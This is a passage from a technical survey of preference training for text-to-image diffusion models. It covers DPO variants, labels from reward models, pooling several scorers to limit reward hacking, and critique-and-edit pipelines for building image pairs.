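Easy pairs cause a different problem. Li, Wu and colleagues built an extreme case by keeping the winners and shuffling the losers, so that most losers came from other prompts. With ordinary DPO, the generator quickly became confident about these pairs and learned to reproduce the winning images instead of learning what made them better. A negative α reduced this by giving less weight to pairs the generator already ranked confidently. *DA-DPO* (2026) used pairs held out from training to find related overfitting to easy pairs in language models that also take images as input.

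Developers who label with a reward model can accidentally create easy pairs by keeping only pairs with a wide score gap or by pairing the best image with the worst. Croitoru and colleagues begin with fewer trainable weights to reduce the risk of overfitting to such pairs.

Li, Wu and colleagues also built ViPO-Image-1M, a dataset of a million pairs from recent generators, split equally among aesthetics, prompt match, text rendering, portraits and composition. Several VLMs filtered and labelled the pairs. When they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on this dataset, the best α was about zero, which makes Poly-DPO the same as ordinary DPO. They conclude that good data makes the more sophisticated loss unnecessary.

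The result shows that ordinary DPO can work well on machine-labelled pairs, but it doesn't show that cleaner labels are the reason. ViPO also has higher-resolution images than Pick-a-Pic, and it has a million prompts with one pair each, while Pick-a-Pic has 58,000 prompts with about fifteen pairs each. The generator had also trained on the winning images alone before preference training. In a separate experiment with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, training on the winners raised GenEval from 0.69 to 0.80, and preference training then raised it to 0.83.

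### Flattening the reference model

*SEE-DPO* (Shekhar, Singh and Zhang, 2024) counteracts the loss of variety by adding a reward for entropy, a measure of how widely the generator spreads its probability over different images, to the training objective. Mathematically, this replaces the reference model's probabilities with p_ref^(1/(1+γ)), rescaled to add up to one, where γ sets the strength of the reward.

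Suppose the reference model makes one of two images 90% of the time and the other 10%, a ratio of 9 to 1. With γ = 1, the ratio becomes the square root of 9, or 3 to 1, so the probabilities are 75% and 25%. With γ = 5, the value Shekhar and colleagues used in two of their three experiments, the probabilities are about 59% and 41%. The tuned generator is then penalised less for making images that the reference model rarely made.

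In terms of errors, the loss becomes

−log sigmoid(−B[(e_w − e_l) − (r_w − r_l) / (1 + γ)])

In the worked case both reference errors are 1.00, so the second term is zero and the entropy reward changes nothing. The loss is still 0.20 whether the errors are 0.90 and 1.05 or 1.05 and 1.20. The entropy term can encourage variety, but it doesn't protect the winner as Diffusion-SDPO does.

Shekhar and colleagues tested the term on SPO with PickScore as the labeller, D3PO with the aesthetic predictor, and Diffusion-DPO with human labels. Without the term, rewards in the SPO and D3PO runs fell steeply and then rose sharply, while the generators produced repetitive, noisy images.

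The D3PO results are the most informative because the entropy term lowered the labeller's own score, from 5.05 to 4.85, but raised the other five scores, as one would expect if it had reduced reward hacking. The entropy term also made the images more varied. The root-mean-square pixel difference between images with the same prompt was 0.37 for the untuned model, 0.25 with D3PO alone, and 0.31 with D3PO and the entropy term.

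The term raised SPO's ImageReward score from 0.19 to 0.59 and its HPSv2 score from 0.266 to 0.283. The evidence on variety is mixed, since two measures based on pixel differences got worse while one of structural similarity and two of entropy improved. The gains were smaller for Diffusion-DPO.

### Letting the reference model move

Kang, Lim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* that Diffusion-DPO leaves the generator too close to the pretrained model to find better solutions, which looks like the opposite of overfitting. To fix this, they replace the reference model with the current tuned model every 16, 32 or 64 updates.

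In the worked case, when the tuned model with errors of 1.05 and 1.20 becomes the new reference, the margin returns to zero and the loss to 0.69, so the pair again strongly influences training, as intended. The danger is that errors of 1.10 and 1.40 would bring the loss back down to 0.20, and the errors could rise further after the next replacement. In practice, Kang and colleagues observed that the errors grew without limit and the images deteriorated.

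They therefore stop replacing the reference model once it has moved too far from the pretrained one. They measure the distance by how much the reference model's error on a sample of winners exceeds the pretrained model's. The threshold thus limits the rise in the winners' error over the whole run, whereas Diffusion-SDPO limits it at each update.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, trained on Pick-a-Pic's human labels with an updated reference model, beat Diffusion-DPO in 67% to 70% of comparisons on three sets of prompts, averaged over five scorers. Its win rate against a model trained only on the preferred images was lower, at 56% to 61%. The training also gave more weight to the noisiest timesteps, but this contributed little. Updating the reference model raised PickScore from 21.36 to 21.88, and the extra weighting raised it to 21.93.

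Making the learning rate five times as high lowered Diffusion-DPO's PickScore to 19.75. So the two diagnoses are compatible, since a generator can change too little overall while some of its updates damage the winners.

### Amplifying a short run

Jiang and colleagues, whose experiment with points on a plane showed overfitting under correct labels, avoid long training and strengthen its effect when generating images. At each denoising step, they run both models and combine their predictions:

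reference prediction + w · (tuned prediction − reference prediction)

When w = 1, the combined prediction is the same as the tuned model's. If the reference model predicts 0.50 for some value, the tuned model predicts 0.52, and w is 5, the combined prediction is 0.60. On Stable Diffusion XL, scores improved as w rose to about 6, then fell. The fall was smaller for models trained for fewer steps. If the images look unnatural, a user can lower w without retraining. However, running two models doubles the time needed to make an image.

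On Stable Diffusion XL, this method won 70% of comparisons with the untuned model, averaged over six scorers and two prompt sets, against 65% for the released Diffusion-DPO model. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, both won 64%, while a variant of the method won 69%. The variant trains one copy of the generator on winners and another on losers, then uses the difference between their predictions as guidance. Each copy trains with the ordinary diffusion loss, so no update is designed to increase the prediction error.

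### Replacing the pairs during training

Fixed pairs also become less relevant as the model changes. *SAIL* (2026) describes a growing gap between a static dataset and the images the model currently produces. The natural remedy is to generate new pairs during training.

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) compared DPO with fixed pairs and DPO with fresh pairs on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Pick-a-Pic. The model trained with fresh pairs did better on all five measures, beating the untuned model in 60% to 83% of comparisons, while the model trained with fixed pairs did so in 57% to 73%. But fresh pairs in practice need an automatic labeller, so using them may reduce overfitting but increase the risk of reward hacking.

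### What changes when a reward model labels the pairs

Much of the evidence in this section comes from training on human labels. Training on a reward model's labels uses the same loss, so a developer who switches to them should expect the same problems with rising errors and repeated pairs, although the labels will contain different kinds of mistakes.

Annotators disagree partly at random. In the ImageReward data, two annotators agreed on about 65% of pairs. If all pairs were equally hard, each annotator would pick the majority's favourite about 78% of the time, since 0.78² + 0.22² is roughly 0.65. The other 22% of labels would go against the majority, and a generator that trains for too long can memorise them. A reward model that always gives the same answer removes this noise.

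Machine labels might be closer to the majority than one person's labels are, but the evidence conflicts. In Li, Wu and colleagues' check on ViPO, the VLM agreed with the majority of raters on 81.2% of pairs. Their paper gives the average person's agreement as both 74.7%, which would put the VLM ahead, and 87.2%, which would put people ahead.

Removing the noise also removes a limit on the margin. If similar pairs get opposite labels 22% of the time, the average loss is lowest when sigmoid(B · margin) is 0.78, so B · margin is about 1.3. The 1.5 in the worked case would already be too high. If a reward model labels all of those pairs the same way, the loss keeps falling however large the margin gets. Reward-model labels could therefore make a generator less likely to memorise odd choices but more likely to exaggerate a real preference.

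Random mistakes may also do little damage. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) flipped labels at random and found that language reward models kept their performance until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong. But a reward model's errors are consistent, so the generator learns them more reliably as the number of pairs grows. *PLC-DPO* (2026), a method for language models, estimates whether each label is correct, reversed or effectively a tie. Such a method may have trouble with consistent errors, because it judges labels partly by the margin of the model being trained, and that model may already have learned the errors.

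In Shekhar and colleagues' experiments, SPO and D3PO, which used machine labels, overfitted earlier than Diffusion-DPO, which used human labels. But SPO and D3PO also generated new images during training, while Diffusion-DPO used a fixed dataset of more than 800,000 images, so the labels may not be the cause. Shekhar and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the dataset.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared human and machine labels more directly in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,250 human-labelled pairs and a growing number of pairs labelled by the open VLM Qwen2.5-VL. The average PickScore peaked at about 8,800 machine-labelled pairs and had dropped noticeably at 98,800. It also fell with purely human labels as the dataset grew from 5,000 to 100,000 pairs, so machine labels can't fully explain the decline.

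Repetition can't explain the fall with human labels either. If the runs kept their standard length of 1,000 updates with 128 pairs each, the generator saw each pair about 26 times in the 5,000-pair dataset but only about once in the 100,000-pair dataset. Pham and colleagues blame the lower quality of the added pairs. But they had ranked the pairs with PickScore and used the best first, so measuring the results with PickScore favours the small dataset.

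People also compared the outputs of two generators trained on the same 5,000 pairs. One generator used only human labels, while the other used human labels for a quarter of the pairs and Qwen2.5-VL's labels for the rest. Qwen2.5-VL's labels matched the human ones 83% of the time. Excluding ties, people preferred the generator trained only on human labels in 57.3% of comparisons for visual quality, 56.3% for general preference and 58.6% for prompt match.

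So the choice of labeller made a difference that people could see, even when the images were the same. The machine labeller was a VLM, but a reward model such as PickScore may make different errors. The PickScore ranking had also removed many ambiguous pairs, on which people disagree most, so the human labels in this test were probably more consistent than those in Pick-a-Pic as a whole.

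## Pooling several reward models

A developer who can't pay for human labels can still avoid depending on a single reward model. If PickScore overrates an image and ImageReward scores it correctly, averaging their scores halves the error, but averaging doesn't help if both models overrate the image by the same amount.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula for this. Suppose that each of J scorers makes errors with variance σ², and that the errors of any two scorers have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is then

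σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

Averaging five scorers with unrelated errors cuts the error variance to a fifth. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.6 of its original value, and no number of scorers can bring it below half. In the selection example from the section on reward hacking, one scorer picked the better of two images 75% of the time. Five such scorers would do so 87% of the time if their errors were unrelated, but only 79% at a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more scorers without limit would raise the figure to 80%.

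Comparing the scorers with each other doesn't reveal the errors they share. If all five overrate saturated images by one point, they give the same scores as they would if saturated images really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed from the scores alone can distinguish these cases, so a developer needs outside evidence, such as human judgement.

Most measurements of how much pooling helps come from language models. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The true figure may be higher, because they measured errors against another learned judge, whose own noise appears as an error shared by all four. They also had a small language model attempt 120 school mathematics problems 32 times each. Choosing the answer with the highest average score from five judges solved 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more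 than a single judge did on average, while about 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32 attempts. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not clearly beat the plain average.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that pooled reward models worked better when they came from separate pretraining runs than when only their fine-tuning differed. Even the better pools did not eliminate reward hacking, because all their members made similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly shows in theory that, as a pool grows, the tuned model approaches the one that is best according to the pool's average reward, even if that average is biased.

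### Syn-Pic and RankDPO

In *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), Karthik, Coskun and colleagues used pooled scores to label an image dataset called Syn-Pic. For each of the 58,000 prompts in Pick-a-Pic's second version, they generated one image with each of four models: Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, PixArt-Σ and Stable Cascade. HPSv2.1, MPS, PickScore, VQAScore and ImageReward then scored all 232,000 images.

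The five scorers are combined by counting wins. Each scorer compares an image with the other three for its prompt, which gives 15 comparisons per image. If four scorers rank the images A, B, C, D from best to worst and the fifth ranks them in reverse, A wins 12 of its 15 comparisons, a share of 0.8. The shares for B, C and D are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.

Their training method, RankDPO, applies the Diffusion-DPO loss to all six pairs that the four images can form, but multiplies each pair's loss by a weight:

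weight = |2^(share of i) − 2^(share of j)| · |1/log(1 + rank of i) − 1/log(1 + rank of j)|

With logarithms to base 2, the weight in the example is 0.337 for A against D, 0.083 for A against B, and 0.026 for B against C. The pair with the best and worst images therefore counts 13 times as much as the pair in the middle. This weighting restores some of the information that a bare label discards, but the share of wins measures how much the scorers agree, not how much better an image is, so an image that all five scorers prefer only slightly still gets a share of 1.

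The main attraction is the low cost. Karthik and colleagues put the cost of Syn-Pic at under $205.60, with $185.60 for generating the images and less than $20 for labelling them. They put Pick-a-Pic at $47,950, or 959,000 comparisons at five cents each. Pick-a-Pic's users were volunteers, so nobody paid that amount, but it is a fair estimate of what such labels would cost. Syn-Pic also reuses Pick-a-Pic's prompts and depends on scorers trained on earlier human choices. If new generators improve beyond what those scorers can judge, somebody will have to pay for human labels again.

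After RankDPO training, Stable Diffusion XL's GenEval score rose from 0.55 to 0.61, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's from 0.70 to 0.74. GenEval uses none of the five scorers, so these gains are fairly good evidence that the models follow prompts better. People comparing images for 450 long prompts also preferred the tuned Stable Diffusion XL to both the untuned model and the released Diffusion-DPO model.

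### How much of the gain came from pooling

Those results combine the effects of new images, new labels and a new loss. Karthik and colleagues separated some of these effects by training Stable Diffusion XL in several ways and testing each version on DPG-Bench, a set of prompts averaging 67 words. DSG is the percentage of questions about the prompt's details that a question-answering model answers correctly from the image. Q-Align rates visual quality from 0 to 1.

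| Training of Stable Diffusion XL | DSG | VQAScore | Q-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.65 | 84.33 | 0.72 |
| DPO, random labels | 75.66 | 84.42 | 0.74 |
| DPO, Pick-a-Pic images and human labels | 76.74 | 85.67 | 0.74 |
| DPO, HPSv2.1 labels | 78.04 | 86.22 | 0.83 |
| DPO, labels from five scorers | 78.84 | 86.27 | 0.81 |
| RankDPO, five scorers, images from Stable Diffusion XL only | 78.40 | 86.76 | 0.74 |
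| RankDPO, five scorers, all images | 79.26 | 87.52 | 0.81 |

Labelling with HPSv2.1 alone gives four fifths of the DSG improvement from using all five scorers. The other four add 0.80 points to DSG and almost nothing to VQAScore, even though VQAScore is one of them, and they slightly lower visual quality. Karthik and colleagues conclude that pooling improves the results further, but without repeated runs, a 0.80-point gain is weak evidence. Random labels, which contain no information about which image is better, raised DSG by more, 1.01 points.

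The images seem to matter more than the number of scorers. When all the images came from Stable Diffusion XL, visual quality ended at 0.74, no better than with random labels on the mixed images. The models trained on Syn-Pic also beat the one trained on Pick-a-Pic's human labels, but Pick-a-Pic's images come from older generators, so this doesn't show that the machine labels were better.

The weights also added little. Ordinary DPO on the pooled labels reached a DSG score of 78.84. Adding only the part of the weight that depends on the share of wins raised it to 79.15, and using the full RankDPO weight raised it to 79.26.

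### Why raw scores can't be added

Karthik and colleagues count wins because the scorers use different scales. In the following example, one scorer rates how well an image matches its prompt from 0 to 1, and another rates beauty from 1 to 10.

| Image | Match | Beauty | Sum of raw scores | Wins out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 3 |
| B | 0.2 | 6.7 | 6.9 | 2 |
| C | 0.6 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 1 |

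Adding the scores makes B the winner, although it barely matches the prompt. Even the worst possible match lowers an image's total by less than one point, so the total depends almost entirely on beauty. Counting wins makes A the winner, because A matches the prompt best and beats C on beauty.

In *BalancedDPO*, Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested this choice. They relabelled Pick-a-Pic pairs by combining HPS, CLIP, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor in different ways, then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on each set of labels. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the tuned model beat the untuned one, according to each scorer.

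| Labels | HPS | CLIP | PickScore | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS only | 90 | 49 | 57 | 14 |
| Aesthetic predictor only | 52 | 27 | 56 | 58 |
| Sum of raw scores | 70 | 32 | 54 | 54 |
| Sum of normalised scores | 84 | 43 | 60 | 62 |
| Majority vote | 85 | 78 | 64 | 69 |

Training on raw sums lowered the CLIP score, which measures prompt match, almost as much as training on the aesthetic predictor alone. One would expect this if the aesthetic score had dominated the sum. Majority voting did best overall.

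The votes may not account for all of the improvement. A model trained on CLIP's labels alone won 58% of comparisons on CLIP's own score, 20 points fewer than the model trained on votes. Tamboli and colleagues also replaced the reference model with the current model every 100 updates. When they used the votes without these replacements, the win rates fell to 63%, 61%, 47% and 54%, against 71%, 57%, 56% and 53% for Diffusion-DPO with human labels. Voting alone was therefore not clearly better than human labels, even when the results were scored by the reward models that voted. The paper reports no comparisons judged by people.

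### Calibrated Preference Optimization

Counting wins solves the problem of scale but discards the size of each win. Calibrated Preference Optimization (CaPO), the method with which Lee and colleagues trained on MPS, VQAScore and VILA together, keeps some of that information. It converts each score into an expected win rate against the untuned generator's images. For each prompt, the generator makes 16 images, and each image's calibrated score is

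average over the other 15 images of sigmoid(its score − the other image's score)

The result always lies between 0 and 1, and adding a constant to all the raw scores doesn't change it. VQAScore is a probability and doesn't follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so Lee and colleagues replace the sigmoid with the image's score divided by the sum of the two scores.

Applying these two conversions to the three images above and averaging over the scorers gives 0.57 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.45 for C. A again scores highest, and B is now only slightly ahead of C because the calculation reflects how badly B matches the prompt.

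Scorers still have unequal influence after calibration. Two images with VQAScores of 0.9 and 0.8 have win rates of 0.53 and 0.47 against each other, while a one-point gap on VILA's ten-point scale gives win rates of 0.73 and 0.27. VILA can therefore outweigh VQAScore in the average.

Lee and colleagues choose pairs using Pareto frontiers. One image dominates another if it scores at least as high with every scorer and higher with at least one. The upper frontier contains the images that no other image dominates, and the lower frontier contains those that dominate no other image. In the example, A and B are on the upper frontier, and B and C are on the lower one. B, the image on which the scorers disagree most, is removed because it is on both frontiers, leaving A as the winner and C as the loser.

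With 16 images, this doesn't remove every conflict. An image that matches the prompt superbly but scores poorly on beauty can be on the upper frontier and still be less beautiful than the lower-frontier image that the program pairs it with.

The loss is different too. Write m for B times the margin, as in the earlier section on soft labels. CaPO's loss is

(calibrated score of the winner − calibrated score of the loser − m)²

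For A and C the gap is 0.57 − 0.45 = 0.12, so the loss is lowest when m is 0.12. The ordinary loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas this one rises once the margin exceeds the target. That should limit exaggeration and some overfitting. But the loss still depends only on the margin, so the errors on the winner and the loser can rise together, as they can in Diffusion-DPO.

The next table shows average scores for Stable Diffusion XL with two losses and two ways of choosing pairs. "Sum" pairs the images with the highest and lowest totals of calibrated scores, so the table doesn't test adding raw scores.

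| Loss and choice of pairs | MPS | VQAScore | VILA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 11.30 | 0.826 | 5.953 |
| DPO, sum | 11.48 | 0.829 | 6.193 |
| DPO, frontiers | 11.54 | 0.834 | 6.294 |
| CaPO, sum | 11.62 | 0.834 | 6.258 |
| CaPO, frontiers | 11.66 | 0.839 | 6.340 |

Both changes improve all three scores. Lee and colleagues also tried training a separate model for each scorer and merging the weights. With the CaPO loss, this did worse on all three scores than choosing pairs from the frontiers.

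CaPO's loss, as well as its pooling, reduces the harm from a scorer's blind spot. When VILA was the only labeller, switching from the DPO loss to CaPO's removed most of the damage to prompt match, raising the win rate on it from 46.4% to 49.6%. The win rate on VILA's own score also rose slightly.

The best test against human labels is a comparison with the released Diffusion-DPO model. Five raters judged images for each of 200 prompts, and CaPO won 52% of the time. Even if all 1,000 votes were independent, the margin of error would be about three points, so the result is a draw. That is still encouraging for machine labels, though CaPO also used newer images and a different loss.

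A better loss can bring large gains without pooling. Zhang and Xiang (2025), in *Diffusion Preference Alignment via Attenuated Kullback–Leibler Regularization*, criticise existing methods for often relying on a single type of reward model, but their own method, xDPO, trains on Pick-a-Pic's human labels and uses several scorers only to evaluate the results.

What xDPO changes is the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If r is the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the reference model's, ordinary DPO implies a reward of β · log r, and xDPO implies

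β · (η · log r + γ · r^n)

where η, γ and n are constants. With all the constants, including β, set to 1, doubling the winner's probability widens the implied lead by 1.69, while halving the loser's widens it by 1.19. In ordinary DPO both changes add 0.69. The formula thus favours raising the winner over suppressing the loser, which Diffusion-DPO often fails to do.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, xDPO raised the ImageReward score on the HPSv2 prompts from 0.125 to 0.737, while Diffusion-DPO reached 0.315. Annotators preferred xDPO overall to Diffusion-DPO on 73.4% of those prompts, and training was about 1.5 times as fast. The base model is weaker than the one in the CaPO comparison, so the two human win rates aren't comparable.

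### When a weak scorer outvotes a good one

Pooling can also make labels worse. In the visible-artefact test described in the section on reward hacking, ImageReward scored the clean image higher in 68% of pairs, while HPS was close to chance. Suppose ImageReward votes with four scorers that can't detect artefacts, so each picks independently at random. ImageReward's vote then decides the outcome only when the other four split evenly, which happens 37.5% of the time. The majority is right in just 57% of cases, so ImageReward alone would be better at detecting broken hands.

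If the other four scorers all favour vivid colour or attractive faces, they will outvote ImageReward more consistently than if they were guessing at random. Karthik and colleagues' pool could have this problem because four of its five scorers process images with closely related networks. PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS are all fine-tuned CLIP models, and VQAScore also uses a CLIP image encoder. The earlier finding that Janus-Pro still produced artefacts when trained with both HPS and an object detector is consistent with this, since neither scorer penalised them.

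*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* removes weak scorers during training. It starts with four scorers, which predicted people's choices in two datasets with accuracies of 60% (CLIP), 73% (HPS), 88% (ICT) and 88% (HP). The group that developed ICT also produced one of the datasets, so ICT's lead over the older scorers may be inflated.

The method adjusts the generator along the scorers' gradients to raise the scores directly, rather than training on labelled pairs. It first generates 50 images per prompt and finds those on the upper Pareto frontier. It then matches the scores of new images to points on that frontier using optimal transport, a technique for moving one set of points onto another with the least total movement. Training reduces the distance between the new scores and their matched points. The target differs from prompt to prompt because the researchers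 found that some prompts allow much higher scores than others. They argue that pushing every image towards the same high score encourages reward hacking.

GPT-4o periodically checks the images for early signs of reward hacking, using a list of symptoms that the researchers compiled for each scorer. If it finds any, the program drops the scorer responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test samples. In the reported experiments, only ICT and HP remained, and training continued with new frontiers built from those two.

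The paper measures how often an image scores higher than the untuned generator's image on several scorers at once. On ICT and HP together, the method did so for 48% of images, against 36% for the best baseline, which trained on HP alone. On all four scorers, the figures were 17% and 14%. This measure reveals when a generator raises one score while lowering another, but if all the scorers share an error, exploiting it counts as a joint improvement.

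Ten annotators also compared images. They preferred the method's images to those from the untuned generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, in 76% of cases, to those from a model trained on a weighted sum of all four scorers in 80%, and to those from a model trained on HP alone in 61%. The paper describes 300 prompts, but every win rate it reports matches a whole number of wins out of 93, so there may have been only 93 comparisons per baseline, with a margin of error of about ten points. Even so, the method beat the model trained on one strong scorer less often than it beat the model trained on four of mixed quality, which suggests that choosing scorers well matters more than having many.

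### What a pooled label records

A pooled label still doesn't show why one image was preferred to another. Syn-Pic stores each image's overall share of wins, but not the results from each reward model. A developer who sees that an image won 12 of 15 comparisons can't tell whether VQAScore scored it lower because of a missing object or ImageReward did because of a deformed face.

Keeping the separate scores would take almost no extra work and would make the labels less opaque. If VQAScore preferred one image and VILA the other, the developer would know that prompt match and beauty probably conflicted in that pair, and could reweight one of them. But the developer still wouldn't know which object was missing, for example, because VQAScore only gives a number. Broad scorers such as PickScore and MPS would explain even less, since they mix many criteria into one score.

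Separate scores would also let a developer discard the pairs on which the scorers disagree. But all five scorers in the ViPO study agreed on only about 21% of Pick-a-Pic pairs, so keeping only unanimous pairs would discard nearly four fifths of the data. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) criticises this kind of filtering as wasteful.

A less wasteful option is to use the votes as soft labels. If four of five scorers prefer an image, setting P to 0.8 in the soft-label loss described earlier gives a target margin of m = 1.39, so the margin no longer grows without limit. RankDPO doesn't do this, because its weights change how strongly a pair affects training but not the margin at which the loss is lowest. Again, the scorers aren't independent. Four related CLIP models that agree may provide little more evidence than one, and a P of 0.8 would then be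 too high.

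## Critiquing and editing an image to make the pair

The labellers covered so far choose between images that generators happened to produce. Zhao and colleagues' Rich Preference Optimization (RPO) instead pairs an image with an edited version of it. One VLM describes what is wrong with the original, another turns the criticism into instructions, and an image editor carries them out.

### One image through the pipeline

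The pipeline has five steps:

1. LLaVA-Critic, an open VLM built to evaluate images and answers, looks at an image and its prompt and writes a critique.
2. Qwen2.5-VL turns the critique into two or three editing instructions of at most eight words each.
3. ControlNet, an add-on that lets Stable Diffusion take a picture as an extra input, redraws the image. Its picture input is the original image, and its text input is the prompt followed by the instructions.
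4. ImageReward scores both versions, and the higher-scoring one becomes the winner.
5. Diffusion-DPO trains the generator on the pair.

In an invented example, the prompt is "a red bicycle leaning against a blue door", and the generator draws a green bicycle with a bent front wheel. LLaVA-Critic might write that the bicycle is the wrong colour and the wheel looks deformed. Qwen2.5-VL would shorten this to "Turn the bicycle red; make the front wheel round". ControlNet then redraws the picture with a red bicycle in front of nearly the same door. If ImageReward gives the original 0.2 and the edit 0.7, the edit is preferred. If ControlNet had distorted the door and the edit had scored −0.1, the original would have been preferred.

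Diffusion-DPO receives only the prompt, the two pictures and which picture ranked higher. But a developer who keeps the critiques can find every pair whose critique mentions colour, which isn't possible with preference labels alone. RPO therefore makes the dataset less opaque, but only partly, because the critique explains why ControlNet changed the image and not why ImageReward preferred one version to the other.

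### Choosing the critic and the editor

Zhao and colleagues chose the parts of the pipeline by testing them on 1,600 images from RichHF-18K, the dataset in which annotators marked flaws. To find the most useful kind of feedback, they had GPT-4o write the editing instructions in four ways:

- directly from the image and prompt
- after writing its own critique
- from LLaVA-Critic's critique
- from the words and regions that the RichHF annotators had marked

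ControlNet carried out the editing instructions, and ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore scored the results. GPT-4o wrote much better instructions from LLaVA-Critic's critiques than it did without a critique, but its own critiques made its instructions worse.

Zhao and colleagues compare using critiques to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The result with GPT-4o's own critiques doesn't fit that comparison well. The benefit seems to come from a second model's judgement rather than from writing reasons down.

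The final pipeline replaces GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-VL, which did better than two other open VLMs, Llama 3.2 Vision and LLaVA-1.6, when all three were given LLaVA-Critic's critiques. That comparison doesn't show whether Qwen2.5-VL needs the critiques. The editing instructions Qwen2.5-VL writes are sometimes wrong. For the prompt "An old, and broken refrigerator, open door and empty", it wrote "Add dust and scratches; replace contents with old food items", although the refrigerator should be empty.

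The main alternative to ControlNet as the editor was InstructPix2Pix, an earlier diffusion model that edits images from written instructions. InstructPix2Pix failed to make detailed changes to a surreal painting of the Italian coast and distorted a picture of Mickey Mouse bodybuilding in a Superman outfit. ControlNet followed the instructions better and kept most of each picture, especially when the original prompt came before the instructions. GPT-4o's comparisons of larger sets of edits also favoured ControlNet. According to Zhao and colleagues, existing editors often produce an image that may score higher but has little in common with the original.

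### Why similar images should teach more

Keeping most of the image unchanged matters because a preference label doesn't show which difference between the two images led to it. If the images differ almost only in the colour of a bicycle, the generator can learn little else from the pair.

Differences unrelated to the label average out over many pairs. Suppose each pair pushes the generator towards the requested colours by 1 unit, while irrelevant differences push it in random directions with a standard deviation of 3. The average random push is about 0.3 after 100 pairs and 0.03 after 10,000. Matched pairs remove most of the irrelevant differences from the start, so they should help most when there are few pairs. They also help when an irrelevant difference correlates with the label, because averaging doesn't remove it. This happens, for example, when most winners come from a newer generator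 with sharper backgrounds.

Reddy, Malhi and colleagues (2026) make the same argument with gradients in *Di3PO*. Standard implementations of Diffusion-DPO add the same noise to both images of a pair. Where the images are identical, their noisy versions are too, so the network's errors there are almost equal and cancel in the loss. Nearly all of the update then comes from the region where the images differ.

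They tested this on spelling. An image generator, Imagen 3, drew pictures with two panels that shared a background and showed the same word, spelled correctly on the left and incorrectly on the right. Splitting the panels gave 300 pairs for tuning Stable Diffusion XL. For comparison, they also made pairs from two separate prompts, which gave the winner and the loser different backgrounds. A text-recognition program then measured the share of words with errors on new prompts:

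| Training of Stable Diffusion XL | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.722 |
| Winners only | 0.721 |
| DPO, different backgrounds | 0.745 |
| DPO, matching backgrounds | 0.646 |

Matching the backgrounds turned a slight loss into a clear gain. But matching should help most on small datasets, and this one had only 300 pairs. The test also measured only spelling, so it would not detect any damage to the rest of the picture.

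*D-Fusion* (Hu, Zhang and Kuang, 2025) reports a benefit on broader prompts about animals' activities, objects' colours and materials, and positions. The method starts with two images for one prompt, one that matches it and one that doesn't. It then regenerates the poor image from the same starting noise, inserting the good image's features at every denoising step in the area that shows the requested objects. The new image matches the prompt and still looks much like the poor one.

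On prompts outside the training set, DPO with these pairs raised Stable Diffusion 2.1's CLIP score by 0.003 to 0.006, about four times as much as ordinary DPO did. CLIP also supplied the training labels, so its score is biased towards both tuned models. A comparison by 22 people is better evidence. They saw one image from each of the three models and picked the best match for the prompt. For all three kinds of prompt, they most often chose the image from the model trained on these pairs.

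Hu and colleagues argue that edited images can't serve the same purpose, because editing doesn't record the denoising steps that their loss needs. This objection doesn't apply to RPO, which uses Diffusion-DPO and so needs only the finished images.

### What happens to the shared part of the image

Cancellation also has a drawback. The loss depends only on the margin, so it doesn't change when the error on the shared part rises equally for both images. If the images share nine tenths of their area, the generator can get worse at all of that area without raising the loss.

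*InpaintDPO* (2025) reports a failure of this kind in a task where the generator draws a new background around a given object. The winner and loser contain the same object, so standard DPO tries to make it both more and less likely. During training, the generator lost its ability to preserve the object. Reddy and colleagues expect the two effects to cancel, but in practice they cancel only approximately, because the network's prediction for one region also depends on the rest of the image. Excluding the object from the loss removed the conflict, but nothing then trained the generator to preserve the object, and its ability to do so still declined.

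Edited pairs gave mixed results in a larger experiment in *Compositional Text-to-Image Generation Via Region-aware Bimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026). A VLM described each image and changed one detail of the description, such as an object's colour. An editing model then altered the image to match, and the VLM removed pairs in which an image didn't fit its description. This produced 94,502 edited images, each with one caption that fits it and another that fits the original.

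The method needs neither a critique nor a reward model, since each image is the winner for its own caption. The table shows the results of training Stable Diffusion XL on this data and some pairs from another dataset. T2I-CompBench, like GenEval, tests whether objects have the requested properties and relationships.

| Training of Stable Diffusion XL | GenEval | GenEval, counting only | T2I-CompBench |
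|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 42 | 43.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 52.3 | 37 | 43.3 |
| DPO comparing images | 53.0 | 15 | 45.6 |
| DPO comparing captions for both images | 60.7 | 52 | 53.1 |
| The same, with more weight on the edited region | 62.1 | 56 | 54.4 |

The third row is closest to RPO. It raised the GenEval scores for colours and two-object scenes, but the counting score collapsed. Bad edits can't fully explain the collapse, because the same data improved counting under the loss in the fourth row. That loss trains the network to predict the noise in an image better with the right caption than with the altered one. It does this for both images of a pair, so each image also serves as a good example.

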